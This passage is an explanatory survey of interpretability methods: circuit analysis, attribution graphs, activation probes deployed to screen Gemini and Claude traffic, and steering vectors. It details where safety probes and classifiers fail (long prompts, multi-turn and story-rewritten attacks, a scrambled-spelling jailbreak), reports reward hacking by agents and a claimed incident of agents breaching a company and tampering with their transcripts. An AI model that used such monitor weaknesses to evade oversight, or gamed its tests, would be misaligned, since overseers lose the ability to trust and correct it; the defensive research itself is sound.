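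Nanda and colleagues checked this account by replacing the network's activations with their formulas. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula involving just one of the five frequencies, and replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the part of the output that the explanation left out was mostly noise.

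The explanation also accounted for grokking, in which networks like this one first memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, get unseen examples right. Here the jump came after roughly 10,000 passes through the data. The team measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies and found that the circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. They still could not predict when the jump would come.

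This is about as good as explanations get, and it took a lot of manual work on a network with one simple job. It also depended on somebody trying the right mathematics. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a similar network that learned to multiply modulo 113, where earlier analyses had found a confusing mixture of all frequencies. Every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of one base number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Once the analysis used exponents, a few clean frequencies appeared, and the network turned out to be adding the exponents. Researchers also can't assume that all networks learn the same algorithm for a task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

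### Activation patching, step by step

Ordinary language has no formula to look for, so researchers find the important components by intervening on them. The basic technique is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a version of it on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They studied sentences with two names, one of which occurs twice. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for instance, the next word should be "Mary". Their measure was the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averaged 3.56, and "Mary" came out ahead 99.3 per cent of the time. To test one head:

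1. Write a second sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that nobody is the obvious recipient.
2. Run the model on the second sentence and save the head's output.
3. Run the model on the original sentence, but replace the head's output with the saved one and let the later layers recompute.
4. Measure the new gap between "Mary" and "John". If it has shrunk a lot, the head was carrying information that the model needed.

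An attention head can affect the output directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues separated these cases with path patching, in which a replaced activation affects only chosen paths and everything else keeps its original value. They started at the output and worked backwards.

Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large direct effect in favour of the right name. These "name movers" attended mostly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to. The team then found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer this attention away from "John". Those four depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated "John". So the model finds the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the one that remains. The signal to avoid "John" depends more on the position of the first "John" in the sentence than on the name itself.

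The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When every other head was replaced by its average output, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the gap between the two names.

The circuit explains less of the model's behaviour than that figure suggests. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that had been contributing little compensated for the loss. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They then searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently. The largest discrepancy they found was 3.09, almost as large as the original gap, so the circuit is not a complete account of how the model does the task. It also leaves out the MLP layers, although disabling all the MLPs after the first one left the model unable to do the task.

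The circuit did suggest an attack. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should make it fail. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt raised how often the model preferred "John" from 0.7 to 23 per cent. The team conceded that someone could have thought of this attack without the circuit.

Barez and colleagues list both studies among the early extensions of circuit research to language models. Researchers still use the Mary and John task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) used it, again on GPT-2 small, partly because success is easy to score.

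### How attribution graphs work

An attention head or MLP layer does many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of whole heads and layers explains little about any one job. Researchers would prefer circuits made of features. Sparse autoencoders find features but do not show how they connect, because a signal from a feature before an MLP layer to a feature after it passes through thousands of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function.

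Transcoders get round this by imitating the whole layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave theirs much the same encoder, decoder and penalty as a sparse autoencoder, but trained them to turn the MLP layer's input x into the layer's output:

loss: ‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

Here z₁ to z_m are the feature strengths. Each feature has a direction it reads from (a row of the encoder matrix) and a direction it writes to (a column of the decoder matrix), with no tangle of neurons in between. For features at the same token, the direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer is simply

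zᵢ × (write direction of i · read direction of j)

The dot product is fixed, and only zᵢ depends on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder features no harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features. In a blind comparison, they could interpret 41 of 50 features from the transcoder and 38 of 50 from the autoencoder.

In March 2025 Anthropic turned this idea into a method for commercial models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With ordinary transcoders, the same concept often shows up as a chain of near-identical features, one per layer, which a single cross-layer feature can replace. In one example this cut the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The largest cross-layer transcoder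 for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

The researchers then substitute the transcoders for the model's MLP layers. In an 18-layer test model, the substitute's top choice of next token matched the original's only about half the time on prompts from which the team had removed the easiest predictions. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which make up the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoders' approximation. They also fix the attention patterns to those of the original run. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

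With attention fixed and the MLPs replaced, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. In a hypothetical example, a feature for saying "Austin" receives 1.2 from a Texas feature, 0.9 from a feature for saying a capital and 0.4 from an error node. The two features account for 84 per cent of the total of 2.5. The other 16 per cent is unexplained, because the error node has no inputs and no interpretation.

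A graph of all these contributions can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so software prunes it to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. A researcher then labels the remaining features and groups those that do the same job. Finally, because the graph describes the substitute, the researcher changes the features in the original model to see if the predicted effects occur.

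### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a current Anthropic product. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

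In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital. Both groups activate features for saying "Austin", which raise the score of that word. Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The researchers tested this by forcing groups of features in the original model to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

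In the best test, the researchers swapped one state for another. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain unless the answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state. Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit the circuit less naturally.

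The swap is better evidence because the team measured the model's answer as well as other features. Their way of intervening guarantees some of the predicted effects on nearby features, but not that the model will say "Sacramento".

Tests of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 supported the broad account of the circuit but not its finer details. The model ran parallel routes, one for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit, and combined them to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

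### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the team says even these show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method can show that a mechanism exists, but an auditor who needs an answer about a particular prompt will usually not get one.

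One reason is reconstruction error, which was 21.7 per cent (normalised) for the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These errors accumulate along a path. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80 per cent of the input to important nodes, but only 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The rest came from error nodes.

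The errors are also worst on the inputs an auditor would most want explained. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get past its safeguards. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders learn from typical text, so they are less accurate on the unusual text that attackers have good reason to write.

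The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. They record what attention carries between tokens, but treat the attention pattern itself as given. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention went there because that "Sally" also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise didn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. In this respect the graphs are a step backwards, because they would leave out the central finding about Mary and John, which was how some heads redirect the attention of others.

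Inactive features can matter too, but the graphs normally show only active ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, which are active by default and are suppressed by familiar names. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to know why those features were off. Feature labels can also be wrong. In arithmetic, where the researchers could check each feature against every possible sum, they found that they had mislabelled several by relying only on text examples.

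Tracing circuits also takes a lot of people's time. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments. In its own summary of the research, Anthropic estimated a few hours per circuit, for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so at an hour per graph, tracing every token of a 400-token reply would take ten working weeks.

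Language models can take over some of this work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a pipeline that groups and labels the features automatically. The paper covers one model and 15 reference graphs, and the pipeline's grouping step ignores where in the model and the prompt each feature occurs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the graphs to a model that takes images, but human experts still derived the final circuits. Automation would make graphs much less work to read, but it would not recover what they leave out.

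### A failure from the real world

Most of these examples are short prompts that researchers chose because they looked tractable. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a failure that developers encounter. Web agents, language models that operate websites for a user, sometimes try to use buttons or search boxes that don't exist.

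The team ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open Chinese model, on live websites. At each step the agent received a list of the page's available actions, and the researchers counted any action not on the list as hallucinated. Over 300 episodes, 32.6 per cent of the agent's 2,071 actions were hallucinated. In these cases the agent had typically chosen a sensible plan, such as searching for a car by model, but invented the search box the plan required.

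They first looked for the components responsible for hallucinated actions. Adding noise to single attention heads or amplifying single MLP layers could make valid actions go wrong, but the results could be gibberish, unlike the agent's own plausible inventions. They then strengthened sets of heads and weakened or strengthened sets of MLP layers together. They also tried steering, which adds a direction to the activations. They took this direction from a linear probe trained to tell hallucinated actions from valid ones.

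| Intervention | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| All heads in layer 22, MLPs in layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| All heads in layers 22 and 27, same MLPs | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Ten heads with the largest measured effects, same MLPs | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Steering along the probe's direction | 85% | 7% |

The top row was the best result from an extensive search over components. If a small circuit were responsible, adjusting it should have worked much better. Steering worked far better, but it gives little insight into why the agent hallucinates. It also lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the text format of the action list, which suggests that the steering direction partly encoded the format.

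Steering is worthwhile only if the agent fails often enough. At the study's failure rate, steering would fix about 277 of every 1,000 actions and break about 47. For an agent that hallucinated 1 per cent of the time, it would fix 8 or 9 and break 69, assuming it fixed bad actions and broke good ones at the same rates as in the study.

A probe could also predict the failure before the agent had written anything. Given a random pair of one hallucinated and one valid action, it ranked the hallucinated one as riskier about 80 per cent of the time. This is scientifically interesting because it shows that the agent is already disposed to make a mistake when it finishes reading the prompt. As a safeguard, however, the probe competes with a few lines of ordinary code that check whether an action is on the list. In this setting, that check would catch every hallucination with no false alarms.

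### Why long runs are hard to trace

Patching needs two runs that differ in one controlled respect, like the sentences with different names. Agent runs rarely come in such pairs. A valid action and a hallucinated one usually come from different pages, tasks and histories, so copying an activation between them changes many things at once. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make pairs by deleting the valid action that the agent had chosen. This produced a hallucination in only 38 per cent of cases, and the two runs then diverged so much that the researchers could not compare the next step.

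The location of the relevant information also varies between steps. Patching showed that the action list mattered much more than the task description, but not which of the list's properties caused the agent's errors. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element earlier. When the researchers corrupted the list in those steps, the agent could recover the element from its own history. A circuit traced through the list would therefore be correct for only some steps.

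A plan may also form gradually. The agent may have committed itself several pages before it names a search box that isn't there, and a graph of the token where the error appears would show only the last stage. To trace the cause, a researcher would first have to know which earlier token to examine. The study did not test attribution graphs on the agent, but the same difficulty would apply to them because each graph covers one token and takes attention as given.

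### Whether anyone relies on it

No AI developer appears to use circuit tracing routinely to run or release models. The closest documented case is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanied the model in February 2026. Anthropic says it "experimented with" attribution graphs, among other interpretability methods, as practical tools in its alignment assessment. This use brings the method close to a release decision, but as an experiment rather than an established check with known error rates.

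Lindsey and colleagues thought that in such uses the method might catch some problems by luck but would very probably miss important ones, so finding no problems should only slightly reassure anyone worried that a model is dangerous. Researchers outside Anthropic can make graphs for popular open models with a library the company released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). For now, the library best suits people who have a specific question about a short prompt and a few hours to investigate it.

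## Probes that classify activations

A probe checks an activation for signs of one chosen property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. This is a much narrower task than tracing a circuit, which can take a trained person hours for a single token and so can't be done on live traffic. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that used probes to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. Google now uses probes to screen what people ask Gemini, and probes have gone further into production than any other tool for examining a model's internals.

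### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes the activation x for token t and computes a score:

s_t = w · x_t + b

The vector w has one weight for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. The function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score s into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the property is present. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (1.5, 0.5), and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is 0.82. The probe flags anything above a threshold that the operator chooses.

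To find w and b, researchers collect examples with a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. They run the examples through the model, save the activations, and adjust w and b to minimise

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

which is close to zero when p matches the label and grows without limit as the probe becomes confidently wrong. The model itself does not change.

A probe's training set can be small. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation. They took the activations from a layer halfway through the model. Because the results depended partly on the random starting weights, they trained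 each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

A probe can also take sparse autoencoder features as its input. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports no consistent benefit from this, but *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that these probes beat ordinary ones when they used each feature's highest value across the text.

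### From token scores to one verdict

A probe produces a score for every token, but an operator needs one verdict for the whole prompt. Averaging the scores works badly on long texts. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, for example, harmless tokens might normally score −1. In one version of the prompt, a single harmless token scores 8 by mistake. In another, ten consecutive tokens contain a harmful request and score 4 each. With a threshold of 0, the probe should flag only the second version.

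| Rule for combining scores | One stray token | Ten harmful tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.999 | −0.995 |
| Highest single score | 8 | 4 |
| Highest moving average | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Highest mean of ten neighbouring tokens | −0.1 | 4 |

The mean misses the harmful request because it averages the request's scores with those of 9,990 harmless tokens. The highest single score catches the request but also flags the stray token. The moving average here is half the current score plus half the previous average, so one extreme token can still push it over the threshold. Only the mean of ten neighbouring scores flags the request without also flagging the stray token.

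An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has two learned vectors, q and v, and computes a weighted mean:

S = Σ e^(q·x_t) (v·x_t) / Σ e^(q·x_t)

This helps on prompts of moderate length. If ten relevant tokens each get 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, they carry 60 per cent of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 0.2 per cent in a prompt of 900,000.

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on very long inputs. They hid harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of code, and also built harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. None of the probes in this table had trained on long prompts:

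| Probe design | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, weighted mean of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, highest single scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, highest weighted mean of ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Designs that look for a peak have the opposite weakness to those that average, because a false peak is more likely in a long text. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of pushing the score over the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens raises a false alarm about 0.1 per cent of the time, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens does so 59 per cent of the time. The ten-token window reduces this risk because several neighbouring tokens have to score highly together. Kramár and colleagues chose that design for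 their further experiments.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem. An attention probe trained that way missed 1.3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the long harmless prompts. But training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations for such long texts do not fit in the chips' memory.

Screening a reply while the model is still writing it is also difficult because the training labels describe whole conversations. If two conversations share the same innocent opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50 per cent throughout the opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic dealt with this problem. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position's loss by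 e raised to its averaged score. A position with an averaged score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2, so the innocent opening hardly affects training. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily, which suits a monitor that can cut off a reply at the first alarm.

### Why a probe is nearly free

A probe adds little computation because it reuses the activations the model already computes to produce an answer. It only has to multiply them by a list of weights and add up the results.

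Cunningham and colleagues calculate the compute needed by a probe that uses every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number, which comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter per token, so this model performs about 54 billion, and the probe adds 0.0007 per cent to that. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many as the probe.

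A probe that uses a single layer needs about 8,000 operations. Attention probes need more, but they do not have to reprocess earlier tokens when a new one arrives. Kramár and colleagues show that a probe can keep two running numbers per attention head, update them with each new token, and then discard that token's activation.

Only those who run the model can get these savings, because a probe needs access to its activations. Customers who see only the text of a proprietary model's replies cannot add one.

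### What rare harms do to an alarm

When harm is rare, most of a probe's alarms are false, even if it wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations. If 100 of a service's 10 million daily conversations are harmful, a probe with that error rate that catches 90 per cent of them raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so a company that blocked every flagged conversation would mostly block innocent people.

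A better use of the probe is to decide which conversations deserve a more expensive check. Say that a language model reads the flagged conversations, correctly confirms 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The table compares this arrangement with some alternatives:

| Design | Conversations the language model reads | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones flagged |
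|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 90 | 10,000 |
| Language model alone | 10,000,000 | 95 | 100,000 |
| Probe, then language model | about 10,000 | 86 | 100 |
| Looser probe (catches 99%, flags 5%), then language model | about 500,000 | 94 | 5,000 |

When a language model checks the traffic that the probe flags, nearly half of the alarms are real, and the language model has to read only 0.1 per cent of the traffic. This setup misses a few more cases, because the language model doesn't check what the probe lets through. Setting the probe to flag more traffic recovers most of these cases, but the language model then has to read far more, and there are more false alarms.

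This calculation is optimistic in assuming that the language model makes mistakes at the same rate on flagged conversations as on others. The harmless conversations that fool a probe are probably harder than average to classify. If the language model wrongly confirmed 10 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent, the third design would raise 1,000 false alarms. A second check therefore helps most when it makes different mistakes from the probe.

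### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same requests:

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity prompts flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
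| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe's error was 2.6 per cent and Flash's was 2.0 per cent, with wide margins of uncertainty, on a combined measure that weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

The team then combined the probe with Flash using two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends those in between to Flash. The best version sent about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than Flash alone, at around a fiftieth of the cost.

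The threshold matters as much as the probe. When the team counted missed attacks less heavily, the same design wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of ordinary prompts, down from 0.7, but missed 16.7 per cent of short attacks, up from 8.6. At 10 million ordinary prompts a day, that is about 50,000 fewer false alarms. The company has to decide how many more missed attacks it would accept in exchange. A more accurate probe would reduce this tradeoff but not eliminate it.

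Kramár and colleagues write that these findings informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. Probes are therefore the only tool covered so far that is in routine use in a commercial product. However, the error rates come from test sets and may differ on live traffic. The study also covered only probes that screen prompts, so it didn't measure how well probes detect a reply that turns harmful partway through.

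### Probes in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen conversations with Claude, mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is and isn't allowed. An early version added 23 per cent to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic.

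In the newer system, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange also goes to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55 per cent of the weight on the probe's score and 45 per cent on the classifier's.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which records a system's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05 per cent. At those rates, out of 10 million exchanges, the classifier would examine about 550,000 and the system would refuse 5,000. If only 100 of the exchanges were harmful, at least 4,900 of those refusals would be mistakes.

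The main gain was a reduction in computing to about an eighth of what an earlier two-stage version needed. That version used a small language model instead of a probe for the first stage. The new system did not refuse less often than the earlier one, which refused 0.036 per cent of production traffic. It did better against attacks, with testers finding one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.009 for the earlier version. The new system's rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single success.

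The probe also improved accuracy because it made different mistakes from the classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku-based classifier. Averaging their scores worked much better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of two separate language-model classifiers, which were more closely correlated than those of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

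These are the best figures available for any internal tool on live traffic, but they only measure how often the system refuses. Anthropic can't count the harmful exchanges that the system missed, because nobody has labelled all of the traffic, so it has to estimate misses from people's deliberate attacks on the system.

### Detecting reward hacking

Probes can also be used to look for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing what the developer wanted, for instance by stealing the answers to a test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) covers three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents. The researchers found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, using a broad definition that included reasoning about hidden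 tests and copying a solution from memory when the instructions asked for original work.

They found a direction that accompanies this behaviour by taking a difference in means:

w = (average activation on hacking examples) − (average activation on honest examples)

Finding the direction requires only two averages and no gradual training. The examples used were simple, synthetic pieces of code. To learn what the direction represented, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One described computer makers who design machines to be fast only when a speed test is running. Another described a machine learning system that cheated by using an almost invisible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither passage looks much like the original code, which is good evidence that the direction represents something more general than a coding pattern.

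Goodfire reports that its probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases that language models missed when monitoring the written reasoning. This matters because written reasoning can be misleading. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

False alarms are also much less of a problem when reward hacking is common. If half of 1,000 runs involve reward hacking, a probe that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest runs raises 450 true alarms and 25 false ones. A developer looking for faulty training tasks can tolerate that false-alarm rate, though it would make a monitor for rare misuse impractical. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause runs or repair tasks that reward cheating, but says it is still researching these possibilities.

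### A cheap rival

Probes use little compute, but this is less of an advantage if the model can check its own work with little extra compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude answers with the type of harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and a sentence of explanation. The model already has the results of processing the conversation in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few more tokens.

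Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At 10 million conversations a day, that rate would still produce about 100,000 false alarms daily.

Self-assessment also takes far more computation than a probe. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a 50-token instruction and answer would take about 2.7 trillion operations. The all-layer probe would need 377 million for a 1,000-token conversation, about 7,000 times fewer. But self-assessment provides a reason that a reviewer can read and requires no labelled examples for each new kind of harm. It could work well as the second check after a probe.

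### What a probe can miss

A probe detects only the kinds of things its training examples cover. Only 41 of DeepMind's 3,175 examples were multi-turn attacks, and the chosen probe missed about a quarter of such attacks in the test. Goldowsky-Dill, who has worked on deception probes, points out that every type of monitor does much worse when its designers don't know what they are looking for. Language-model monitors also improve when given a few examples, but they can at least attempt a general question such as whether a conversation is harmful. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

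Probes may also learn a correlate of the property instead of the property. A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations has so many weights that it can almost always separate 3,175 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training data therefore doesn't show that the probe has learned the property. Success on new data of the same kind can still come from an accidental pattern, like the brackets that Smith and colleagues found in their harmful-intent data.

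In the Gemini results, the chosen probe seems to respond partly to a prompt's topic as well as to its intent. It wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7 per cent of harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5 per cent of harmless conversations about it over several turns. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. Classifying the text itself doesn't avoid the problem, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did even worse on the harmless cybersecurity questions. An average error rate over all traffic hides the greater effect on people who defend computer systems or do legitimate research.

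One way to test whether a probe detects more than surface wording is to compare it with a classifier that only counts words. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues did this with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the data. Probes and TF-IDF classifiers tended to perform best, and the best of them beat the best language-model monitor on six of nine tasks. This is encouraging for monitors that need little compute, but less so for the idea that they need a model's internals, because a developer doesn't need activations for any task where word counts do as well as a probe.

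Finally, a probe works only on the model it was trained on. Because the residual stream has no natural axes, the same information can lie in different directions in two models. A probe with w = (1, 0) scores the activation (1, 0) as 1. In an equivalent model whose stream is rotated by a quarter turn, that activation becomes (0, 1), and the probe scores it as 0. Cunningham and colleagues used one probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for their experiments and another on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the final system.

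Retraining a probe for a new model doesn't take much work, because the labelled texts can be reused and training needs little compute. It takes more work to choose a new threshold and measure the error rates again, which the operator has to do before the new model goes live. A separate classifier that takes only text as input avoids most of that work.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

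### Whether a probe counts as understanding

Probes are the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability, so it matters whether they count as a success for the field or are only classifiers that need little compute.

The argument against counting probes as mechanistic interpretability is that a probe describes no mechanism. It shows that information about a property is present in an activation, but not how the model computed that information or whether any later layer uses it. An activation may contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the answer. Barez and colleagues caution researchers about what they can conclude from the presence of information, and their survey classifies probing separately from mechanistic methods. The probe designs that worked best in Gemini also add a small neural network before the scores, which makes it harder to say what they detect, although Google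 can use them without knowing that.

The case for counting probes as mechanistic interpretability starts from the idea that features are directions in activation space. If that is right, the weight vector w of a good linear probe is a candidate for such a direction, and the probe has located where the model represents something. This understanding is modest, but it can help predict behaviour. For example, Aghzal and colleagues trained a probe for web agents that could often be used to predict that an agent would invent a button before the agent had written anything. Barez and colleagues also include monitoring among the safety applications of mechanistic interpretability, despite how they classify probing.

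The probes in Gemini and in Anthropic's classifiers seem closer to ordinary classifiers. Their makers judged them by cost and error rates, and would presumably have replaced them with any text-based method that did better on both. Goodfire's direction for reward hacking is harder to categorize, because the researchers studied what it represents as well as how well it detects reward hacking. The internet passages suggest that it corresponds to a general concept of gaming a test. That evidence doesn't fully support the word "know" in the title, because a direction can accompany cheating without contributing to it. A more direct test is to add or remove the direction while the model works and see whether the model cheats more or less.

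## Steering a model by changing its activations

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. Researchers can use it to test what a direction does. It can also change the model's behaviour without retraining, although developers usually have easier ways to do that.

### How to make and use a steering vector

The simplest recipe needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Anthropic has used "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Researchers run the model on both, record the activation at the last token of each, and subtract one from the other:

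v = x(fictional) − x(real)

To steer, software replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

and the later layers carry on from h′. A positive α pushes the model towards treating the situation as fictional, and a negative α pushes it towards treating the situation as real.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the prompts give (3, 1) and (1, 2), so v is (2, −1). If the activation during a test is (2.5, 1), subtracting v gives (0.5, 2). A later component that uses the first number to detect fiction will now detect little of it. But the second number has doubled, and if another component uses it to represent politeness, the model will also become more polite. The vector contains every difference between the two prompts, including any the researcher didn't intend. Averaging over many pairs removes incidental differences in wording, but not a difference that accompanies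 the concept every time.

A vector can also come from a single neuron, or from a written description that a second model converts into an activation, as in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide many more. Changing the strength of one SAE entry from z to c while keeping everything else fixed is the same as adding (c − z)d to the activation, where d is that entry's direction.

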